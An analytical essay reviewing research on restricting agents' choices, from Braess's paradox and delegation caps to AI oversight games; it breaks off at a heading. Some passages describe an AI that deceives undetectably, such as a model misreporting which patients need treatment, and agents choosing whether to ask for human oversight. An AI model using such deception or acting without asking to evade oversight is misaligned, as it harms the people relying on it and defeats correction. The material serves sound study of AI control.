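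A shield can list the safe actions before the agent chooses, as the smart home governor does. It can also wait for the agent's choice and replace that choice only if it is unsafe, much as a permission system might intercept a command from a language-model agent. Replacement interferes less visibly, but it can distort the agent's learning. If the agent isn't told about the replacement, it will credit the result to an action it never carried out.

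How safe and how restrictive a shield is depends on its model. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a warehouse and must not fall off a loading ramp. The short route takes 10 steps and leaves one free space between the robot and the edge, while a safe detour takes 16. The floor is slightly slippery, so the robot sometimes slides one space sideways, but never two. A shield with a correct model blocks the space at the edge if a slide from there would end in a fall, and leaves the short route open. The robot never falls, and it can learn to make 100 deliveries in 1,000 steps.

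If the model allows for slides of up to two spaces, the shield blocks the short route as well. The robot still never falls, but it makes only 62 deliveries in the same time. If the model is accurate for a dry floor but the floor is wet, the shield will still approve every step on the short route. If the robot then slides two spaces on 1% of its trips along that route, it will fall about once in every 100 of them.

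An error that lets the robot fall is easier to discover than one that makes the shield overcautious. A fall shows the designer that the model is wrong, and the robot itself may learn to take the detour, though only after the kind of accident that the shield was supposed to prevent. With an overcautious shield, the robot never takes the short route, so its records contain no evidence that the route is safe, and the missing 38 deliveries look like a normal consequence of keeping the robot safe. The designer would have to test the floor separately, or let the robot try the route under supervision, to find out that the prohibition achieves nothing.

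## When fewer choices make everyone better off

A single agent that chooses well can't gain from losing an option, because anything it does under a ban was also possible without one. But when several agents interfere with each other, banning the same action for all of them may leave each one better off than when they could choose freely.

### How a new road can slow everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses a version in which six cars travel from A to B, through either C or D. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a long road, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. The narrow road comes first on the route through C and last on the route through D. With three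 cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

Suppose the city opens a link from C to D that takes 10 minutes plus one per car. A driver who normally goes through C can now turn onto the link and use both narrow roads. This takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, two fewer than before. But the narrow road into B now has four cars, so the three drivers who come through D need 93 minutes. One of them can cut this to 92 by switching to the link as well. Traffic settles with two cars on each of the three routes, and all six drivers need 92 minutes, nine more than before the link opened.

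No driver can improve on this alone. Someone who gives up the link, for example, needs 93 minutes. The traffic has therefore reached an equilibrium, which in symbols means that, for every agent i and every other action a′ open to it,

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff, aᵢ its own action and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. Each agent's action is then a best response to what the others do. Nothing in the definition makes the result good for anybody. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares the paradox to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

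If the city closes the link again, all six drivers lose one of their three routes and save nine minutes.

A ban can make everyone better off only if it forbids something the agents would otherwise do. Oesterle proves that an equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any restriction that still allows all of its actions, because the agents lose only alternatives they had rejected. A governor that wants to improve on the worst equilibrium must therefore forbid at least one action that agents choose in that equilibrium.

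### The price of treating agents alike

Oesterle also turns the paradox into a two-player game with three actions. Actions a and c are the ordinary routes, and b is the route over the link. Action b is a best response to whatever the other player does.

| What the governor forbids | What the players do | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both choose b | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| b, to both players | One chooses a, the other c | 2 and 2 | 4 |
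| b and c, to player 1 only | Player 1 chooses a, player 2 chooses b | At most 1, and at least 4 | 5 |

The split in the last row follows from the other numbers. If player 2 chooses b, player 1 would get 1 by also choosing b, so it can't get more than 1 by choosing a. Player 2 gets the rest of the 5.

A governor that has to apply the same rule to both players can't reach a total of 5, because it would have to leave a and b open to both, and both would then choose b. Equal treatment therefore lowers the total by one point. The two bans have the same average degree of restriction, 1/3, but the unequal one places the whole burden on player 1, who ends up no better off than without a governor. If the governor drew lots for the two roles, each player's expected payoff would be 2.5, compared with 2 under the equal rule, but one of them would still get 1 or less.

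Real roads probably don't offer this extra point, as two new calculations suggest. In the network with six cars, closing the link brings the total travel time to 498 minutes, and no other assignment of cars to routes does better, even if the governor can treat each driver differently. The total of 5 also doesn't fit two drivers on a symmetric Braess network whose link always takes the same time. If one driver takes a and the other takes b, their combined travel time equals one driver's time when both take b plus one driver's time when they split between a and c. If payoffs count minutes saved, the total is therefore 1 + 2 = 3. The game shows that equal treatment can lower the total payoff, but a city that closes a link for everyone may not lose anything by treating drivers equally.

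In other games, no rule that applies equally to all players helps. Suppose two players choose between b and c. They get 4 each if both choose c and 2 each if both choose b. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 6 and the other gets 3. Both choose c, for a total of 8, and forbidding c would halve the total. The best total is 9, but to reach it the governor would have to make one player choose b and get 3 instead of 4.

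This example shortens one in Oesterle's thesis that has a third action, a. He states that both players choosing c is the only equilibrium and that no restriction can help. But in his table, both choosing a is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each, and forbidding a would remove it. His point holds in the shortened version, which leaves out a.

Equal rules work least well when agents should do different things, as with the 100 drivers who had to spread over two roads in the earlier example. Besides drawing lots, Oesterle suggests attaching a condition to the rule, such as opening the freeway only to drivers who stay on it for more than 20 miles. All drivers then face the same rule, which he considers fair on average. But it is fair only if everyone makes long trips equally often, since a driver with a ten-mile commute could never use the freeway.

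### Two firms and a limit on output

Restrictions can also help agents whose actions are quantities. Oesterle and Sharon (2022), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, use a standard model of a market with two firms. Each firm decides how much to produce, the price is 120 minus the total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first one's profit is

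q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂)

The firm's profit is zero if it produces either nothing or 108 − q₂ units, and is highest halfway between, so its best response is 54 − q₂/2. Both firms are at their best response when each produces 36 units and earns 1296.

Both firms would earn more by producing less. If each produces 27 units, the price is higher and each earns 1458, or 12.5% more. But they won't keep to 27 if they can choose freely, because either firm can raise its profit to about 1640 by producing 40.5 units while the other stays at 27. The other firm's profit then falls to about 1094.

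A cap of 27 units solves the problem for the firms. It also makes their decisions easy, because 27 is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does. But the cap forbids 75% of the range from 0 to 108. Oesterle looks for the smallest ban with the same effect and finds that forbidding only the outputs between 27 and 54, or 25% of the range, is enough. A firm that wanted to exceed 27 would then have to produce at least 54, and flooding the market that much should be unprofitable.

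### The narrower ban fails by a hair

The jump costs nothing, however. This check of the narrower ban is new, and it treats 27 and 54 themselves as allowed.

| Output of the two firms | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 36 (nothing forbidden) | 1296 | 1296 | 2592 |
| 27 and 27 | 1458 | 1458 | 2916 |
| 54 and 27 | 1458 | 729 | 2187 |

If both firms produce 27, either can switch to 54 and still earn 1458. The other firm's profit then falls by half, and it can't recover any of the loss by changing its output, because 27 is already its best response to 54. One firm producing 54 and the other 27 is therefore also an equilibrium, and the firms together earn less there than they would with no ban.

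This follows from an appendix to Oesterle's thesis, which lists the equilibria for any ban around 36 according to how far the ban's two edges are from 36. If the upper edge is exactly twice as far away as the lower one, there are three equilibria. In one, both firms are at the lower edge, and in the other two, the firms are at different edges. This case applies here because the edges, 27 and 54, are 9 and 18 units from 36. The text after the list nevertheless gives 27 units each as the unique equilibrium. Oesterle judges restrictions by their worst equilibrium, and by that standard this ban lowers joint profit by 15.6% instead of raising it by 12.5%.

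The governor can keep both firms at 27 by forbidding every output between 27 and 55, which is only 26% of the range. A firm that jumps to 55 then earns 55 × 26 = 1430, less than it would earn by staying at 27. Oesterle's search algorithm removes outputs in small steps and may have gone slightly past the boundary, which would explain why his experiments still show a gain of about 12.5%. But the ban has almost no margin for error. If it ended at 53, a jump would earn 1484, enough to give a firm a reason to make it.

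A badly placed ban can also hurt both firms. If the governor forbids outputs between 30 and 38, only 7% of the range, both firms move up to 38 and earn 1216 each, less than they would with no ban.

Even a ban that works makes only the firms better off. The objective in this example is their joint profit, which leaves out the buyers. When output falls from 72 to 54 units, the price rises from 48 to 66. The usual measure of buyers' gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 2592 to 1458. Buyers lose 1134, while the firms gain 324. The governor is in effect running a cartel, which a competition authority would normally try to break up if the firms had formed it themselves.

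### Closing roads and charging tolls

In one of Oesterle's traffic simulations, cars drove on a five-road network like Braess's and always took the route that was fastest at the moment. A governor that learned by trial and error could close roads as long as at least one path stayed open, which gave it 15 combinations to choose from. It received the current travel times but no information about the paradox. Over 500,000 steps, it learned to close the link. The cars then split about evenly between the two remaining routes, and the mean travel time fell from about 17 to about 15, the best that closures can achieve on this network.

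A real city couldn't try out closures for half a million steps. Oesterle identifies this as a problem for any governor that learns, because agents need time to settle after each rule change. The governor therefore rarely sees a rule's full effect, yet its decisions have to be acceptable from the start.

He also compared closures with tolls on a random network with 59 junctions and 56 cars. The toll on each road was proportional to its congestion, meaning the extra time the road took compared with when it was empty. Closing one road and charging tolls each reduced the mean travel time by about 3%.

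Tolls lengthened trips more for drivers who valued money more, while with the closure, the value of money made no difference to travel time. Oesterle gave the drivers different values of money, from 0 for a driver who ignores tolls to 5 for one who makes long detours to avoid them. With tolls, each additional unit added 0.74 steps to a driver's travel time, so a driver at 5 needed almost four steps more than a driver at 0, on trips that took roughly 17. Results were similar in two other random networks, where each unit added 0.52 and 0.51 steps with tolls.

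If poorer drivers are more reluctant to pay, as seems likely, these tolls would slow them down most. But tolls don't always have this effect. Oesterle also tested networks that layer Braess's pattern up to 20 times. With few layers, tolls again slowed the drivers who mind paying, but with more layers they slowed the ones who don't. In these networks, closures saved a few percentage points more time than tolls and remained nearly neutral between the two groups.

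Tolls of this type are poorly suited to Braess's paradox because they can't target the link. In Oesterle's networks the link takes the same time however many cars use it, so its toll is always zero. The governor has to charge for the congested roads on either side instead. Drivers who take the link need both of those roads and pay twice, which still discourages them from using it, but everyone else pays too.

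Oesterle adds that tolls do much worse if the toll counts as part of the cost of a trip. This is true for drivers, but it overstates the loss to society, because whoever collects the tolls can spend the money on something useful or give it back.

The comparison also makes closures look fairer than they may be. It measures only whether people who value money differently have different travel times, but a closure can also favour some destinations over others. Oesterle shows this with two overlapping Braess networks, in which one road is the harmful link for one trip and an ordinary road for the other. Closing that road cuts the travel time from 17 to 15 when nearly everyone makes the first trip, but raises it from 25 to 26 when nearly everyone makes the second. Closing another road as well would cut the second trip to 24 but raise the first to 18, which is longer than with every road open.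 The governor therefore has to monitor traffic and change its closures when demand changes, and when both groups are on the road, one of them may well be worse off.

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) gives Braess's network two starting points because demographic groups in segregated cities often begin their commutes in different places. The same change to the roads can therefore affect them differently.

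### Closing parking spaces and network paths

A governor can also leave every route open and make the most popular one less attractive. In another of Oesterle's simulations, drivers choose between two car parks with 10 spaces each, one of which is slightly closer to where most of them want to go. If all the spaces in the closer car park are open, most drivers head for it and jam the road that leads there. Oesterle varied the number of open spaces in this car park from 0 to 10 and found that drivers did best on average with 6, so the governor should close 4. With those 4 closed, more drivers try the other car park, and traffic spreads over both roads. Closing all 10 would again send everyone the same way. If the degree of restriction were measured by counting forbidden routes, it would be 0 throughout, although the governor clearly influences where people drive.

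Computer networks can have a similar problem. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026) describes a data centre with about a thousand processors that run a language model. The original network had many paths between any two processors, and the software assigned traffic to them without checking which were congested. The engineers replaced it with one with exactly one path between each pair. Throughput rose by 15%, and the 99th-percentile wait for the first piece of an answer fell by 40.6%.

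These are a company's own figures from several weeks of operation. Chen also concedes that this is not strictly Braess's paradox, because the old software never reacted to congestion and so never reached an equilibrium. Part of the gain probably comes from how the new design spreads the load, rather than from the reduction in paths alone. But the case does show that removing spare paths can slow recovery when something breaks, a drawback that Oesterle's traffic simulations leave out. The old network moved traffic to another path within microseconds, whereas in the new one central software has to find a detour, which takes milliseconds. Chen considers this acceptable because the programs that serve the model can repeat a failed request. A city might need a closed road again after an accident, and its drivers can't simply repeat the trip.

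### When a ban has nothing to improve

A ban only removes possibilities, so it can't raise the best result the agents could reach together. It can help only if they would otherwise fall short of that result, by bringing them closer to it.

Oesterle shows how the gap appears and disappears in a version of Braess's network where two agents divide their traffic between the link and an ordinary route. He varies b, the time that the long roads take. If b is below 5, neither agent wants to use the link, and if it is above 17, sending all traffic over the link is best for both. A restriction can help only when b is between 5 and 17, and it saves each agent at most one unit of travel time. For values of b between 5 and 9, the ban that Oesterle calls optimal has the same weakness as the one in the market. At b = 7, it leaves the agents indifferent between avoiding the link and sending half of their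 traffic over it. If both send half over the link, they are worse off than with no ban.

The possible gain from closing roads is also limited when the delay on each road is a fixed amount, possibly zero, plus an amount proportional to traffic. Chen cites a proof by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos that when drivers on such a network choose their own routes, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the best possible. Closures can therefore reduce it by at most a quarter. Braess's paradox can reach this limit, as in the example Chen gives, where closing the link reduces everyone's travel time from 2 to 1.5.

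Savings on an ordinary network may be much smaller than in these examples, or zero. To get his random networks, Oesterle generated networks, amounts of traffic and destinations until he had cases where closing a road helped. The 3% saving is therefore weak evidence of what a closure would achieve on a network chosen without this condition. The selection may also favour closures in the comparison with tolls, since tolls could still reduce congestion on networks where no closure helps.

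There is better evidence that the paradox occurs outside textbooks. Oesterle cites a proof that it is very likely in large random networks with the right density of roads and amount of traffic. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* calls it neither rare nor anomalous and refers to observations in New York, Boston and Seoul. But a governor can't infer from three cities where the paradox has occurred how often closing a road would help.

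The examples also assume that agents settle into an equilibrium. People who play Braess's routing game repeatedly tend to approach it, but agents built on language models do so less reliably. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 such agents play the game and varied how the prompt described earlier rounds. The agents came closer to equilibrium when they received a summary instead of the full history, were told how much better they could have done instead of just their payoff, and saw only their own past choices. With other descriptions, they could stay far from equilibrium or keep fluctuating. A governor that assumes equilibrium could therefore mispredict how a closure will affect such agents, even if it knows the network perfectly.

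Finding the right roads to close is also hard. A network with only 40 roads has more than a trillion combinations of open and closed roads. Oesterle cites a 2006 proof by Roughgarden that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n/2 of the best one on every network with n junctions. For 59 junctions, that factor is almost 30. This worst-case limit can't apply where delay grows in proportion to traffic, because leaving every road open there is within a factor of 4/3 of the best closure. A governor that can't search all the combinations therefore risks fairly little by closing nothing on such a network, but it may risk a great deal where delays rise steeply once a road fills up.

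## Why partial control can beat full control

On Oesterle's trade-off curve, full control gives the best result if the governor knows which actions to order. A governor often lacks this knowledge, and may then serve its own goal better by leaving some decisions to agents who know more.

Suppose a city council orders road salt for a depot before each winter storm. The council wants safe roads and little waste, but only the depot's manager knows how icy the local roads are. If the council fixes the quantity, the depot gets the same amount before a light frost and a blizzard. If the manager chooses the quantity, it can follow the weather, but it will also reflect the manager's own wishes. The council therefore has reason to give the manager some choice and to limit it.

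The council gains nothing by giving the manager a choice if the manager knows no more than the council does, or if the council can easily get the facts and decide for itself. It also gains nothing if the manager's goals differ so much from its own that the manager's knowledge doesn't help the council.

### The best cap for a biased agent

Economists call this the delegation problem. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe the standard model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1984. The right decision, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The agent prefers the decision θ + b, where b is its bias. The governor's loss from a decision d is (d − θ)². The governor cannot pay or fine the agent, so, like Oesterle's governor, it can only choose which decisions to permit.

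In this example, 1 stands for 100 tonnes of salt and b = 0.25, so the manager always wants 25 tonnes more than the roads need, perhaps because residents complain about ice but not about the salt bill. The loss figures below are new calculations from Holmström's assumptions.

If the council permits a single quantity, the best one is 0.5, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. If it permits everything, the manager overshoots by 0.25 every time, and the loss is b² = 0.0625. Complete freedom is already better than a fixed order. Under a cap c, the manager orders θ + b when that is below the cap and c otherwise, so the expected loss is

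L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.75, and the loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.042, half the loss under a fixed order. The cap affects the manager's order only when the roads need more than 50 tonnes, and the average need in those storms is 75 tonnes. So the council sets the best fixed order for the heavier half of the storms and leaves the lighter half to the manager.

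| Bias b | Best cap | Loss under the best cap | Loss if everything is permitted | Loss if one decision is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.5 or more, the best cap is 0.5. The manager then wants at least 50 tonnes even when the roads need none, so every order is exactly 50 tonnes, and the council might as well permit only that amount. Once b exceeds about 0.29, complete freedom is worse than a fixed order, but the best cap still beats both until b reaches 0.5, so a governor that compared only complete freedom and a fixed order would miss the best option.

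The result also holds if the loss is the number of tonnes by which the order is wrong, rather than the square of that number. The best cap is still 1 − b. At b = 0.25, a fixed order and complete freedom both give a loss of 0.25, and the cap reduces it to 0.19.

In Holmström's model, the council never needs to forbid anything below the cap. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, find more generally that the best permitted set is an unbroken interval if the agent's preferences are close enough to the governor's. They apply the theory to a monopolist who has information the regulator lacks.

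When there are only a few possible states, gaps between the permitted quantities can be valuable. Suppose every storm needs either no salt or 100 tonnes, and the council permits only those two quantities. When the roads need none, the manager would like 25 tonnes, but 0 is closer to 25 than 100 is, so the manager orders nothing. When they need 100, the manager orders 100. The loss is zero, although the manager is as biased as before. If the degree of restriction is measured by length, two isolated quantities have zero length, so the degree is 1, the same as under a fixed order, even though the manager still chooses between the two quantities for each storm.

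### An agent can know too little or too much

A manager who knows nothing about the storm expects a need of 50 tonnes and orders 75. The expected loss is then 0.146, much higher than under a fixed order. A manager may also be well informed before some storms and ignorant before others. In that case, the cap of 75 tonnes beats the fixed order only if the manager is informed before more than 60% of storms.

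An agent may also have to make an effort to learn about the state. Ball and Gao (2024) study permitted sets that encourage this effort. One option is to combine a cap with a gap in the middle. The gap removes the compromise that an uninformed agent would choose, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. Another is to permit one extra decision that is too high in every state, which the agent will use only after learning that the state is very high. The governor loses whenever the agent chooses it, but can gain more from the information the agent gathers.

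The governor sometimes does better, though, when the agent knows less. Suppose the manager's forecast shows only whether the storm will need more or less than 50 tonnes, and the council permits orders of 25 and 75. When the forecast is for less, the manager expects a need of 25 and would like to order 50, which is equally far from both permitted orders. If the manager chooses the smaller one, the council's expected loss is 0.021, half of what it is with a perfectly informed manager under the best cap. (Permitting 76 tonnes instead of 75 would break the tie while barely increasing the loss.) The council does better because a manager with a crude forecast can't exaggerate the need by a little, as a perfectly informed one can. The only exaggeration available is 50 tonnes, which is more than the manager wants.

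Anesi and Seidmann prove that this is a general pattern. If there are at least four states and the bias is neither very small nor very large, the governor prefers some less expert agent to a fully expert one with the same bias. So it matters how agents can use their local knowledge against the governor, as well as whether they know more.

### Why the governor doesn't just ask

The council could ask the manager how icy the roads are and then decide for itself. But the manager, who wants more salt, has a reason to exaggerate, and the council knows this.

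The council can also infer the roads' need from the manager's order. Under the cap of 75, an order of 50 tonnes means the roads need 25, so the council would now prefer to send 25. If it does, the manager will order more next time, and the council can no longer infer the need. Delegation therefore requires a governor that keeps its promise not to interfere, even when it would prefer a different decision. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) examines governors that can only partly keep such promises. It finds that if the bias is small, it's best to let the agent make any decision below a threshold.

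Oesterle's governor learns from the agents' choices and keeps changing its rules, so it provides no guarantee of this kind. An agent that foresaw this might avoid its preferred action to hide its preference.

The council could also inspect the roads. This would be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.042, the loss that remains under the cap. With software agents, inspection may take little effort because the governor can often read the same files as the agent. But a governor that read and understood everything would be doing much of the agent's work.

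### When the governor doesn't know what the agent wants

The best cap depends on the manager's bias, b, which the council may not know. If b were known to be 0.25, the best cap would be 0.75. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, its average is still 0.25, but the best cap falls to about 0.71. This is because the best cap depends on the average of b squared, which gives the larger bias more weight.

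Uncertainty about an agent's preferences can justify giving it more discretion. *Robust Delegation*, by Alonso, Gan and Hu, shows this by looking for the permitted set with the best worst case when decisions can have several dimensions. That set can even include actions that would never be best for the governor. The governor could also let agents choose between different sets of rules, so that their choice reveals something about their bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that this is unnecessary if the governor's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error, because a single cap for everyone is then best.

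Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a more extreme uncertainty, in which the designer doesn't know whether an AI system shares the designer's goal or wants to do as much harm as possible. The AI recommends which patients to treat. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who doesn't. The designer controls only which facts about the patients the AI receives, and also checks that the AI's claims agree with what is already known, such as the share of patients who need treatment.

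In the paper's example, 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, a helpful AI says so, for an average gain of 0.4 across all patients. A harmful AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That claim matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats the 60% who don't need it, for an average loss of 0.6.

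The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI a less informative fact, such as one that separates 19% of patients from the other 81%. The AI can then no longer get the larger group treated, because half of 81% is more than 40%, so no consistent lie could make treatment look worthwhile for that group. The AI can now gain or lose at most 0.19 for the designer. Among these options, the designer should tell the AI nothing if the weight on the best case is below 50%, give it the fact about the 19% if the weight is between 50% and about 66%, and give it the more informative fact if the weight is higher.

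But partial trust isn't always useful. Fudenberg and Liang show that if fewer than a third of a group need treatment, any increase in the possible gain brings a proportional increase in risk. A designer who simply weights the best and worst cases should then trust the AI completely or not at all. Fudenberg and Liang's harmful AI is also about as bad as an agent can be, since it knows the truth and wants the opposite of what the designer wants. The depot manager, by contrast, wants more salt when the roads are icier, as the council does.

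Perfect agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for delegation. A manager with no bias and no information would order 50 tonnes every time, and the council's loss would be twice what it is with the informed manager who has a bias of 0.25 and works under the best cap. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about an AI agent's reach, meaning what it is able to do, which affects the problems it gets to work on. A misaligned agent with greater reach can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little. However, delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment.

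People can also misjudge the bias. In the model of *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a person can delegate to an AI system, act without information, or spend effort working out the right answer. Delegation is better than acting without information if the average squared bias is below the variance of the state, which in the salt example means b² < 1/12. If the bias is 0.4 but the council believes it is 0.2, the council expects to lose 0.04 by letting the manager choose freely but actually loses 0.16.

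### The dining diplomats

Oesterle tested whether agents and a governor can achieve more together in a game he calls the dining diplomats' problem. Agents sit in a circle, and each plays a card at every step. Each agent sees only its own card and its two neighbours' cards. The governor sees the whole circle and decides which cards each agent may play. The governor's goal is for everyone to play the same card.

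The agents and the governor learn by trial and error. The governor receives a reward of 1 if all the cards match and 0 otherwise. In the ungoverned and partly governed systems, each agent receives 1 if its own card matches its neighbours' cards. In the system that Oesterle calls fully controlled, the agents receive the same all-or-nothing reward as the governor. He ran each system ten times at each of four sizes, for 5 million steps per run.

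| Agents and cards | Ungoverned | "Fully controlled" | Partly governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | Succeeds, but not perfectly | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 and 5 | Succeeds with difficulty | Good | Good |
| 15 and 7 | Earns nothing | About half as good as partly governed | Best of the three |
| 20 and 10 | Earns nothing | Earns nothing | Full agreement in at least 15 to 20% of steps, in four of ten runs |

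At the largest size, the partly governed system forbade about half of the cards. With ten agents, it usually left each of them two or three cards out of five.

The agents' local rewards are much easier to learn from than the governor's reward. If 20 agents choose among ten cards independently and at random, an agent matches both neighbours about once in 100 steps, while all 20 match about once in 10¹⁹ steps. But agents can match their neighbours without all 20 matching. Suppose ten agents in a row play card 3 and the other ten play card 7. Sixteen of the 20 agents match both neighbours and have little reason to change, but the governor gets no reward. If the governor forbids card 7 to everyone, the agents at the borders between the two groups can match their neighbours by playing card 3, and agreement can spread from there.

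In Oesterle's interpretation, the governor knows which overall states are desirable but not how to reach them, while the agents know when they agree locally but have no overview. Neither kind of knowledge is enough alone in a large circle, but combining them sometimes works.

### What the experiment doesn't show

Allowing everyone only card 1 is a very simple form of full control, and it gets agreement in 100% of steps at every game size. A person could write this rule by hand, and the governor doesn't need to know anything that the agents know. Learning failed to find the rule in the largest game, but this reflects the learning method and doesn't show that full control can't work there.

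The system that Oesterle calls fully controlled wasn't fully controlled, because its governor could allow several cards, and at the larger sizes it did. The two governed systems restricted agents to roughly the same degree, and the important difference between them was the agents' reward. The experiment therefore mostly compares agents that receive useful feedback with agents that don't, under governors with the same powers. A fairer test would force a governor to allow exactly one card and reward it for each local match. Oesterle and his colleagues have published their code, so somebody could run this test.

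The degree of restriction in the largest game is also weak evidence that the governor had learned a good balance, because the governors started with random rules that forbade about half of the cards, and this one ended up forbidding about half too.

Ten runs per system is also a small sample when results vary this much. At the largest size, the partly governed system had all four successes in the 20 runs. If both governed systems were equally likely to succeed, it would get all four about 4% of the time. This is suggestive, but I wouldn't put much weight on it without more runs.

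Oesterle and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the agents' goals were strongly correlated with the governor's. When all the cards match, every agent gets its full reward too. In terms of the delegation model, the bias is close to zero, so the game doesn't test how well a governor can use agents whose goals differ from its own.

The experiment still shows a learning problem in which freedom helps. A governor that must learn good rules from rare rewards can benefit from agents that get more frequent feedback, even if it could in principle do without them.

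### A penalty for restricting agents

The governor in these runs lost no reward for forbidding cards. Oesterle also tried the weighted objective, which reduces the governor's reward in proportion to the degree of restriction. It produced much worse results, even when he left the penalty out of the score. The governor dropped nearly all its restrictions early on and only later found new ones that worked better. In many runs it never earned any reward, even in small games.

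This is probably because the penalty gives immediate feedback and the reward doesn't. Before the agents have ever agreed, the governor can learn only that lifting a prohibition improves its score. But with no prohibitions, it may never find out what the agents could achieve. This could have happened even if the weight wasn't too high. In the largest game, allowing only card 1 has a degree of restriction of 0.9, so at any weight below 1.1 it scores better than earning nothing without restrictions.

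The result therefore doesn't show that a governor has to choose between valuing freedom and reaching its goal. Introducing the penalty later may help, since the governor could first learn rules that work and then test which prohibitions it can drop. Oesterle doesn't report trying this.

### Oversight as a game

In these models, the governor sets limits and the agent chooses within them. Recent work also considers AI agents that can choose whether to ask a person for help. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same moment the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In every other case, the action goes ahead.

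Suppose the agent is about to do something dangerous. In one of their experiments, a violation costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Both players receive the same reward:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is the best combination, and neither player gains by switching away from it alone. The same is true of acting and trusting, because asking loses 0.1 if the person isn't overseeing, and overseeing loses 0.1 if the agent isn't asking. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 doesn't change this. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe combination of policies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. They also rely on a result that learning in such games leads to an equilibrium, but neither result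 guarantees that the equilibrium will be the safe one.

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that benefits from acting instead of asking cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem trivial because whatever benefits one benefits the other. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4, or 400 times the maximum difference in a single step. Over a long task, the guarantee therefore depends heavily on how closely the rewards agree.

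The players learned to cooperate in the experiments. One experiment used a small grid with lava that the agent hadn't encountered in training. The person could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so they replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the rates at which the agent asked and the person oversaw fell from about 50% to 28%. The players may have avoided the bad equilibrium because they asked and oversaw so often at the start that the two frequently coincided.

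The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tools such as email or a smart lock, often with incomplete instructions. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at similar rates. This is a good example of partial control, because always asking wastes effort and never asking causes harm. But a language model played the human overseer, and the researchers built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always prevented a violation. A real person gets tired, overlooks things and may not recognise the danger.

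*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides, so the person knows something about her own goals that the agent doesn't, and the agent knows something she doesn't. The agent can learn something about what she wants by asking and seeing whether she trusts or oversees, but it learns nothing from her if it acts without asking. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even when the proposed action is probably fine, because her response may help the agent with later decisions.

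In this version, overseeing is no burden to the person unless the agent asks. This makes the bad equilibrium in the table less stable. A person who expects the agent to act loses nothing by being ready to oversee, and if she is ready, the agent does better to ask. In practice, this means having somebody on call who does other work until a request arrives. Being ready becomes a burden if she has to watch the agent all day in case it asks.

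## What limits and approvals cost today's AI agents

Overman and Bayati chose the penalties in their experiments, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For agents built on language models, companies and researchers have begun to publish figures on some of the real drawbacks of limits and approvals. Most of these figures concern programming, and many come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which has a commercial interest in agents that run with few interruptions.

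The cleanest way to measure how much a limit hinders an agent is to give the same model the same tasks several times and change only what it may do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints. An experimenter can therefore switch such a limit on or off without changing the model.

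The results that matter are how many tasks the agent completes, how often it does something harmful, how long the work takes, and how much human time it needs. Delay and human time can differ a lot. Approving a command may take the user five seconds, but if the request comes just after they have gone to lunch, the work stops for an hour.

### Why one number misleads

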